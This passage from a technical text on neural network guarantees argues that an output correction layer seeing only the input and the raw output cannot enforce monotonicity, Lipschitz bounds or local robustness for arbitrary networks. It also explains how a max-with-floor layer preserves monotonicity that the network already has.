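The network with a dip, described in an earlier section, returns 0.2 at x = 0.2 and 0.1 at x = 0.3. Each output is allowed on its own, so a layer that receives only one of them cannot detect the decrease and correct it.

Changing the correction doesn't solve this if the layer uses only the input x and the raw output at x, and must guarantee monotonicity for any network. A flexible network could produce the highest possible corrected output at 0.2 and the lowest possible one at 0.3, so every possible output at 0.3 must be at least as high as every possible output at 0.2. The same is true for every pair of inputs, so their ranges of possible outputs can't overlap except at an endpoint. If all outputs lie between 0 and 1, at most ten inputs can have a range of width 0.1 or more, and at almost every input the range is a single value that the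 network can't change. For a Lipschitz bound, the range must be a single value at every input, because inputs arbitrarily close together must have nearly equal outputs whatever the network computes.

To enforce standard robustness around a known data point x̂, the layer can also run the network at x̂ and keep the output for each nearby input within δ of the result. If an input is near two data points, however, there may be no output within δ of both results. Sivaraman and colleagues' correction can enforce monotonicity because it also uses the network's outputs at other inputs.

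However, an output layer can preserve a property that relates the network's outputs at two input points, if the network already has that property. For example, if neither f nor the floor ever decreases as a chosen input variable increases, then max(f, floor) never decreases either.
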